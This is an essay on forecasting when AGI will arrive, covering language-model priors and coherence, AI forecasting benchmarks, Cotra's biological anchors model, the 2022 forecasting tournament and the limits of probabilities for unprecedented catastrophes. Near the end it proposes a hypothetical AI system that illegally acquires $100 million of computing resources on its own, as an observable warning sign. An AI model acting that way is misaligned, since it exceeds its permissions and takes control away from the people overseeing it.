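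Language models can learn fairly accurate lengths for pharaohs' reigns from historians' records, but they have only opinions to learn from about when superhuman AI will arrive. A forecaster who averages GPT-4's estimate of 2042 with the experts' estimate of 2047 may therefore be counting some of the same opinions twice.

Training can also affect a model's answers in ways that don't reflect anyone's opinion. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is much more common in text. Forecasts could be similarly biased toward years that people often write about, such as 2050.

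A model can also strongly prefer some answers when nothing makes them better than the others. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, used a newer method that reads the prior from the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer, without a chain of questions. They treat the result as a summary of the model's behaviour and don't assume that the model follows Bayes's rule. In one experiment they gave small versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 random strings of letters, and asked how many places along the alphabet the letters had been shifted to encode each string. The strings were meaningless, so all 26 answers were equally good, but each model favoured certain shifts. The estimates had little uncertainty, and the favoured shifts differed between models. A clear and repeatable answer from a language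 model is therefore not evidence that it knows anything about the question.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) report in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* that the probabilities a language model gives to sentences are a poor guide to what is possible. They compared pairs of sentences such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is odd but possible, and the same sentence ending in "brake", which is impossible. In the hardest comparisons, where the impossible word was related to the topic and the possible one wasn't, each of the 35 models gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones.

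Michaelov and colleagues tested models without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and they deliberately didn't ask the models questions. A current assistant could easily say that a brake can't write a parking ticket. But the result is a reason to be cautious about reading a prior for an unprecedented event directly from word probabilities. People have written a great deal about AI taking over the world, so a model can assign those words a high probability whether or not the event is likely.

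### Do the probabilities fit together?

An alternative is to ask a model for its probabilities and check whether they obey the rules of probability, as Khemlani and colleagues did with people. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Each model gave a prior for who was the doctor, a posterior after learning that one of them had recently performed surgery, and the shares of doctors and of nurses who perform surgery.

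In at least 99% of sessions, the models said that no nurses perform surgery. If so, the doctor must have performed it, and the posterior should be 100% whatever the prior was. GPT-4o's posteriors tended to be lower. Claude's were 100% in every session that asked about the shares first, but had a median of 95% when that question came last. Someone who is certain that nurses don't operate should not answer 95%, and the order of the questions should not matter, though Vitali and Banaji call the differences minute in practice. The models were about as accurate as the people in an earlier study. The order of the questions affected people's answers too, but less.

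Irrelevant information could also change a model's confidence, though under Bayes's rule it should not. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 science questions with unrelated passages, and its average confidence in its answers fell from 85% to 71%.

Later models do better on some of these tests. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested five systems on cases where a variable's name suggests one relationship and the numerical examples show another. It fitted a Bayesian model to each system's answers after up to five contradicting examples, then used it to predict how much weight the system would still give the name after 8 to 20. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.87 or more for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the correlation was −0.80, because it followed the examples faster than predicted. It is reasonable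 to describe the other four as having a prior that gives way to evidence, at least on this kind of task.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested updating more directly in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They invented protein families with made-up names, gave models a prior over the families and the probability of each experimental result, and compared the models' posteriors with the correct ones. Models that answered without reasoning generally broke Bayes's rule. Modern reasoning models computed the posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

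A good model can now do the arithmetic of Bayes's rule reliably if someone supplies the prior and the likelihoods, but for AGI those are in dispute. When a model has to supply its own probabilities, the results are less consistent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the law of total probability. For example, suppose a model gives a 40% chance that spending on computing power will slow, a 5% chance of AGI by 2036 if it does, and a 15% chance if it doesn't. Its overall probability for AGI by 2036 must be 11%. The least coherent model was about 4.5 times worse than the most coherent, and longer reasoning didn't help. Persistent incoherence on a question was also a sign that the answer was wrong, so forecasters can use coherence to check a model's probabilities even when nobody knows the right answer.

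### Language models as forecasters

Coherent probabilities can still be wrong, and the usual way to check them is to compare forecasts with what happens. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems on questions about the future and compares them with superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments. Some questions come from prediction markets, and others are generated automatically from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts.

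The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, and 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

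They seem to have caught up slightly sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found that the scores of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. Cassi's system, which searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often need judgement about one-off events.

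Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so the institute has to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on entirely different questions. The institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. In the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters add that many questions reward access to data more than judgement, and that some of the many systems entered will do well by chance.

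Market questions have a further weakness, because the systems can see the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how a forecaster would score by copying that price. Of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, 442 did worse than this, and none reliably did better after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A good score on these questions may therefore depend heavily on the traders' judgment.

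Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having ten professional forecasters compete against bots each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of the ten best bots, where zero would mean a tie with the professionals.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
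| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference is far too small to show that the professionals were better forecasters, but four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months.

### What the scores can say about AGI

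Part of the skill of forecasting ordinary events should carry over to unprecedented ones, because in both cases it helps to look for base rates, avoid overconfidence and notice when a deadline is too short. There would be little reason to trust a system's forecasts about AGI if it could not forecast ordinary events.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these. Questions about AGI are often conditional, since they depend on things like investment and regulation. The institute is now testing systems on Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay many times from the same position to count how often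 each outcome follows, which they can't do with history.

Good forecasters have also done unusually badly on AI. Both human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly expected progress to be slower than it was, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated progress over the last 18 months more than AI experts did. Matching superforecasters is therefore a weaker reason to trust a language model's forecasts about AI than its forecasts about elections.

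The scores also depend very little on how a system handles small probabilities. Suppose two systems give identical answers to 199 questions, but on the last one, about an event that doesn't happen, one gives a probability of 1% and the other 10%. Their Brier scores would differ by about 0.00005, which is 1/400 of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. But the difference between 1% and 10% could determine whether a government prepares for AGI.

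Finally, a system like Cassi's does well partly because it searches for recent, relevant information, such as new polls before an election. If asked when AGI will arrive, it would mostly find benchmark results and other people's forecasts. Its answer would depend on how it weighed them, and no resolved question has tested that weighting.

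## How forecasts of AI have compared with events

Nobody can score a forecast of when AGI will arrive until it does. But people have been making predictions about AI for almost seventy years, and enough of the narrower ones have reached their target dates to compare them with events. Some overestimated progress and others underestimated it.

### Early predictions of human-level AI

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

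Simon and Minsky were extrapolating from real successes. In 1956 a program by Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. Few people can do that, so it seemed reasonable to expect programs to do easier things soon. But programs that could prove theorems could not recognise a face or follow a children's story, and researchers needed several more decades to build ones that could. The dates Simon and Minsky gave passed without their forecasts coming true, but nobody can check their calibration because they gave no probabilities.

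Later forecasters instead estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, and predicted that AGI would arrive when computers could match it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s. Only the 2010 prediction has proved wrong so far, but the method's predictions spanned 30 years.

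### The biological anchors model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a much more detailed version of the same idea. She asked when a developer could afford enough computation to train a transformative model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that her report was the forecast of transformative AI he found most informative.

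Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation had gone into producing one. There are several ways to count this, which she called anchors. The research organisation Epoch AI summarises them, with the weight she gave to each:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
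|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much as one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as fast as the brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network as fast as the brain, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
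| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes between 12 days and 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much as all animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% of her probability for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. Her "horizon", which differs from METR's time horizon, is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. The horizon matters because a model that learns from year-long projects needs far more data than one that learns from single sentences. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any given time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode.

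She then estimated when someone could pay for this much computation. She assumed its price would halve every two and a half years until it was a million times cheaper. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and this cost to double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years.

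Combining these gave an 8% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 300 billion times as many. Together, Cotra's rates for prices, spending and algorithms multiply the effective computation available for training by about 2.5 each year. At that rate, closing the gap takes 29 years, until 2049. This leaves out the rapid rise in spending she expected before 2025 and the limits she put on later growth, which partly offset each other.

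### Which input was wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander compared Cotra's inputs with what had happened. He used a 2025 review by John Crox, which took measured growth rates from Epoch AI. Developers had been multiplying the raw computation in their largest training runs by 3.6 each year, and better algorithms had made each operation 3 times as useful each year, for a combined gain of 10.7 times a year. Alexander writes that Cotra had expected a gain of 3.6 times a year, but that is his figure for raw computation alone, and her own rates after 2025 give about 2.5.

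With growth of 10.7 times a year, the 300-billion-fold gap takes 11 years to close instead of 29, and the forecast date moves from 2049 to 2031. Most of the error comes from algorithms. Cotra expected them to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by 200%. Over ten years, those rates compound to gains of 14-fold and 59,000-fold. Correcting only this input moves the date to 2035.

Cotra had relied mainly on a single study of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, the program that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. The study found that this amount had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not practise on it directly, as they could on a fixed test. Later research found that progress is slower on an easy task like AlexNet's, where researchers have already found the simple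 improvements, than at the frontier, where there is still a lot of room for improvement. Even 70% a year, without her adjustment, would have been much too low.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model, and that she expected many people to change the number. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out at the time how little evidence supported it. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had entered key growth rates as fixed numbers instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. He seems to have been right, since the model gave 8% to 2030 and the corrected calculation puts the middle of the forecast near that date.

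Two other criticisms are harder to assess. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, pointed out a weakness in Cotra's estimate that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. She based it on comparisons, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, that would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But a tenfold error in that estimate moves the date by only about two and a half years at Cotra's rate of growth, and by one year at the measured rate. Alexander found that using only the most plausible anchor also barely changes the forecast.

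The other criticism is that social pressure shaped the conclusion. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a reader suggested that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable again. Alexander replied that she had little freedom, because hardly any other research on algorithmic progress existed. The reader answered that Cotra had found about five other reasons to shorten her forecast in 2022, so she did have choices. Outsiders cannot settle this, but the same criticism applies to any model whose author can see the answer while choosing the inputs, including Davidson's.

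Karnofsky defended the biological anchors model in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the criticisms he had heard. The model has held up well as a way of showing that transformative AI was plausible this century, but less well as a way of showing how soon it might come.

This evidence concerns only the growth rates. Nobody knows whether 3 × 10³⁴ operations is the right requirement, because nobody has built the system. Alexander's judgment that the model's forecast was about twenty years too late depends on current expectations of AGI, which could also be wrong.

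### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. They forecast alone and then in teams, wrote down their reasons, and could win prizes for good arguments.

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

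| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

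Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Multiplying the probabilities in each column makes the results about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', but this treats the four outcomes as independent. They aren't, since the same improvements in language models probably raised all four. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is closer to three. Someone who thought in 2022 that the two groups were equally likely to be right about the pace of AI would therefore have some reason to prefer the experts on that question now, though not a decisive one.

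Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields had nearly identical scores, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. The experts had also expected faster progress on green technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the median superforecaster expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

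Neither group beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

The superforecasters also predicted several of the inputs to Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) calculates the model's output using their numbers.

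| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2 years at first, then longer | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Resulting median date | 2050 | About 2090 |

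The superforecasters' figure of $35 million was already too low by July 2023, almost a year and a half before the forecast period ended. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $400 million training GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, which is more than ten times the superforecasters' figure but well short of Cotra's $1 billion. The superforecasters came closer than Cotra on algorithms, though their question covered only image recognition. Even so, their forecast that the computation needed would halve every 1.6 years was too slow. With algorithms improving at 200% a year, it halves in under eight months.

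With the superforecasters' own numbers as inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their direct forecasts were lower. They gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, and gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by then. They gave such a year only a 3% chance by 2100, which is inconsistent because the period to 2100 includes the period to 2070. Khemlani's participants made the same kind of mistake, and the experts in the tournament made a larger one, giving such a year a 16% chance by 2070 and a 10% chance by 2100.

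### Surveys of AI researchers

Zhu and Griffiths compared GPT-4's answer with an expert survey that Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts have run several times. It asks people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2061. The date moved only one year earlier, to 2060, in the 2022 survey, but thirteen years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared.

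That jump looks like a delayed reaction, but the survey results aren't enough to show this, because different people answered each time and the answers depend heavily on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast in 2023 was 2116, down from 2164 the year before. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the 2023 dates for tasks and occupations should be close, but they were 69 years apart. This gap due to wording is more than five times the thirteen-year jump, which suggests that many researchers had no settled forecast and worked one out when asked.

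### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. The other forecasts below are from November. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had changed its forecast.

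| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Same panel, superforecasters | Same event | Median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown |
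| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |

The forecasts are of different events, which partly explains the gaps between their dates. The panel's milestone requires AI to master every occupation, including the hardest to automate, whereas AI could replace AI researchers while still being poor at jobs such as nursing management. The panel's dates would also be later if they included the possibility that the milestone comes after this century. A person could consistently expect automated AI research in 2027 and the panel's milestone some years after that.

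Twenty years is harder to reconcile. The AI Futures Project gives a substantial chance that AI will surpass experts at nearly everything before 2028, and that event is close to the one the panel forecast. Its members think that AI able to do AI research would quickly improve itself at everything else. Their main evidence for the November update was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The panel answered before that estimate existed. The median panellist may have changed their mind since, or may doubt that faster research would lead so quickly to gains in every other kind of work.

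### Bad priors and slow updating

A forecaster can be wrong because they started with a bad prior or because they updated too slowly. These errors need different remedies, and the pattern of a forecaster's revisions can help distinguish them. Someone who follows Bayes's rule should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they expect next year's evidence to move their AGI forecast earlier, they should move it earlier now. A bad prior therefore tends to produce one large correction followed by small ones in both directions, while slow updating produces a series of corrections in the same direction.

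Cotra's 2020 figure for algorithmic progress was a bad prior, chosen when there was little else to go on. In December 2022, Epoch AI published an estimate that better algorithms were halving the computation needed every nine months. Using that estimate in the rough calculation above, with nothing else changed, gives 2037 instead of 2049. Anyone who kept using the 2020 figure after December 2022 was updating slowly.

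Cotra's own median had already moved to 2040 in August 2022. Her chance of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, compared with the 8% for AGI by that year from Davidson's method. She now works at METR, and few people follow AI progress more closely, but in January 2026 she was still too cautious about the year ahead. In five areas she chose one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she scored them as of 13 August:

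| Area | 80% forecast | 20% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film of over ten minutes fit for a festival: not done |
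| Designing games | Make a simple visual novel: probably done | Make a text adventure as good as an acclaimed one: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: unclear |

It was unclear whether AI could write a publishable mathematics paper, because AI agents had solved more than a dozen open problems but people doubted that they could explain the work well enough. Little of that doubt remains. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles a decades-old problem about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026).

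Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of tasks completed is weaker evidence against her forecasts than that suggests. If her probabilities were right, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, and it had done three or four by mid-August. A final total of five or six would be an ordinary result for a well-calibrated forecaster. She also notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI, and that people she respects had told her in January that she was too bullish.

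Forecasters have revised their expected dates for AGI in both directions. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), some people inside AI companies moved their dates later during 2025. Models trained to reason had become much better at mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, but that skill did not carry over to booking a flight or organising an event. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project moved from 2032 to 2031 and then to 2033 within eight months. In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier forecasts and somewhat more confidence in them, and in November it moved them much earlier. Slow updating alone would produce a more regular pattern.

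Selection also makes it hard to judge who forecast well. In 2021 Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, wrote a year-by-year story about AI up to 2026. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* is an interview with him about that story. He had imagined programs that organise several calls to a model into one worker, much like the software around today's AI agents. The interviewer notes that some of his other predictions did not come true. The record is impressive, but people went back to the story because it had turned out well, while other forecasts from 2021 have been forgotten.

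### Whether the surprises discredit base rates

Defenders of the outside view can reasonably reply that events with a 2% chance do happen, and that a tournament with 38 resolved questions should contain a few. Predicting no change did as well as skilled people across the whole tournament. Someone who abandoned base rates after the Olympiad result would have done worse on nuclear weapons, and worse still on hydrogen.

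The reply works for the tournament in general but less well for AI. The misses were all about AI and all in the same direction, and the superforecasters gave the four outcomes an average probability of under 10%. They also greatly underestimated the cost of the largest training run, although they could have looked up the recent trend. Many of them estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor. This in effect used a base rate from things that grow slowly for a quantity that has been doubling several times a decade or faster. Their mistake was choosing the wrong reference class, which is the general difficulty with forecasting from reference classes.

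The surprises since 2022 are strong evidence that AI will go on beating forecasts of test scores, but weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Benchmark results have predicted other benchmark results better than they have predicted how much work AI does in offices. Simon saw a program prove theorems and concluded that the rest of human thought would soon follow. A forecaster who sees models win Olympiad gold earlier than expected and moves the date of AGI forward by the same amount may be repeating his error.

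### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

Forecasters would like to identify the people who were most accurate on resolved questions and trust them on unresolved ones, and the tournament was partly designed to test this approach. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero, so the most accurate people were about as worried as the rest.

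This leaves nothing to settle a large disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Hadshar notes that superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and that there is limited evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects, the distant future or unprecedented events. Forecasting AGI involves all three. The experts have no long-range record either.

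For questions about years after 2030, the organisers used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions scored best. People who were good at this gave lower estimates of the risk from AI. The top fifth of experts, a group of only five people, put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they knew and had talked to for years. A high score under this method can therefore reflect agreement within a small community rather than accuracy.

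A forecaster who is wrong about the speed of AI progress isn't necessarily wrong about its danger. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and raised it to 1% when told to assume AGI by 2070. Experts raised their estimate from 2% to 6%. Even assuming AGI, the superforecasters' estimate was half the experts' original one. The remaining disagreement is about what AGI would do once it existed, and no benchmark provides evidence about that.

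More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he has, that would be substantial evidence in the experts' favour, because they gave it nine times the probability that superforecasters did. If he hasn't, hardly anyone should change their mind, because superforecasters gave that outcome only about 1.09 times the probability that experts did.

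## How precise a probability for an unprecedented event can be

Two people can see the same years pass without an event and still disagree about how likely it is. Suppose that in 1956 a doubter gave AGI a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving in the first year of research, and an optimist gave it 1 in 50. Both then updated their estimates with Davidson's formula, using yearly trials and one virtual success, until the end of 2026.

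| | Doubter | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI within ten years, as seen in 1956 | 1.0% | 17% |
| Chance that 70 years would pass without it | 93% | 41% |
| Chance of AGI in the next ten years, as seen at the end of 2026 | 0.9% | 7.8% |

The two forecasts began a factor of 17 apart and are now a factor of 8 apart, almost entirely because the optimist's forecast has changed. The 70 years without AGI were 2.3 times as probable on the doubter's view as on the optimist's, which is only weak evidence for the doubter. Another decade without AGI would be even weaker evidence, since the doubter gives it a 99% chance and the optimist 92%. If AGI never came, the two forecasts would stay more than a factor of two apart until about 2850.

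Evidence can bring the optimist and the doubter together sooner only if they gave it different probabilities. If the optimist gave AI a 90% chance of passing some test next year and the doubter gave it 10%, the result would shift the odds between their views by a factor of nine.

### Probabilities that depend on the framework

For some events, evidence of that kind may be missing altogether. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* calls a probability canonical if it stays stable across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The chance of a giant asteroid striking the Earth is canonical, because astronomers keep observing orbits and every reasonable estimate has to use their observations. According to the essay, the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe is not canonical, because the data only narrow it to a wide range, and where someone's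 estimate falls in that range depends on the framework they started with. The economist Charles Manski calls such a quantity partially identified.

The essay takes its example from two analogies for AGI. Nick Bostrom has compared building AGI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AGI could kill everyone, answered with a parable in which AGI is an approaching asteroid. An account based on either analogy fits the history of AI so far, in which no catastrophe has happened, so that history gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

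Averaging over the rival accounts doesn't remove the problem. Suppose one account gives catastrophe a 60% chance and another gives it 2%. Someone who considers the first nine times as likely as the second will put the overall chance at about 54%, while someone with the opposite weights will put it at about 8%. Evidence that is equally likely under both accounts won't change either average.

The essay derives a limit on this gap by treating each framework as a programming language. A theory's prior halves with each extra bit of program needed to express it. The total length of the programs that translate each language into the other limits how far two frameworks can disagree about the odds between two theories. If that total is ten bits, their odds can differ by at most a factor of about 1,000. Nobody can measure this length for the worldviews of real people, so the size of the limit is unknown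 in practice.

New evidence can also widen disagreement. If a company's new model finds many unknown security flaws in software, someone who thinks in Yudkowsky's terms may conclude that AI is outpacing human control and raise their estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks in Bostrom's terms may see a warning that will prompt governments to act in time, and lower theirs. The essay models the gap between their estimates as a random walk. If closing the gap takes 20 steps, and 40% of observations widen it by a step while the rest narrow it by one, they will need about 100 observations to agree. If 49% widen it, they will need about 1,000, and if more than half do, they will probably never agree.

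The weakest part of the argument is the claim that both accounts fit the record equally well. People who disagree about catastrophe usually also disagree about algorithms, companies and governments, where others can check their predictions. Under Bayes's rule, an account that needs adjusting after every surprise becomes less probable relative to one under which the result was likely, even if, as a defender could reply, either account can be adjusted to fit whatever happens. The 2022 forecasting tournament gives the essay some support, however, since accuracy on its resolved questions had almost no correlation with views about the risk to humanity.

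The event can also be hard to define. Some writers define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but nobody can confirm within a finite time that a loss is permanent, because people might recover later. Any test that gives an answer after a finite time will therefore misclassify some futures. Forecasters can avoid this by asking about an observable event, such as extinction by 2100, though that event may no longer be the one that matters.

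The essay proposes that people with rival views agree in advance on an observable step that would have to come before the catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates. Its example is an AI system that illegally acquires $100 million of computing resources on its own. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* similarly separates estimates that people can check, such as how often current safety techniques fail, from the final probability of doom, which depends on a series of further judgements about things that have never happened.

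### The case against using the estimates in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a stronger conclusion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They start from the political principle that a government must justify limits on people's freedom without relying on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts AI because of a 10% risk must therefore be able to explain that figure.

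They see three ways for a forecaster to do that. One is to count similar cases, which fails because of the reference class problem. Another is to use a trusted model of how the event would happen. Scientists can do this for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones, and they can use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of how people would lose control of AI.

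The remaining justification is a good record on other questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that such a record proves little about forecasts of rare events. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, so it greatly overestimates one-in-a-million dangers. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it takes about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

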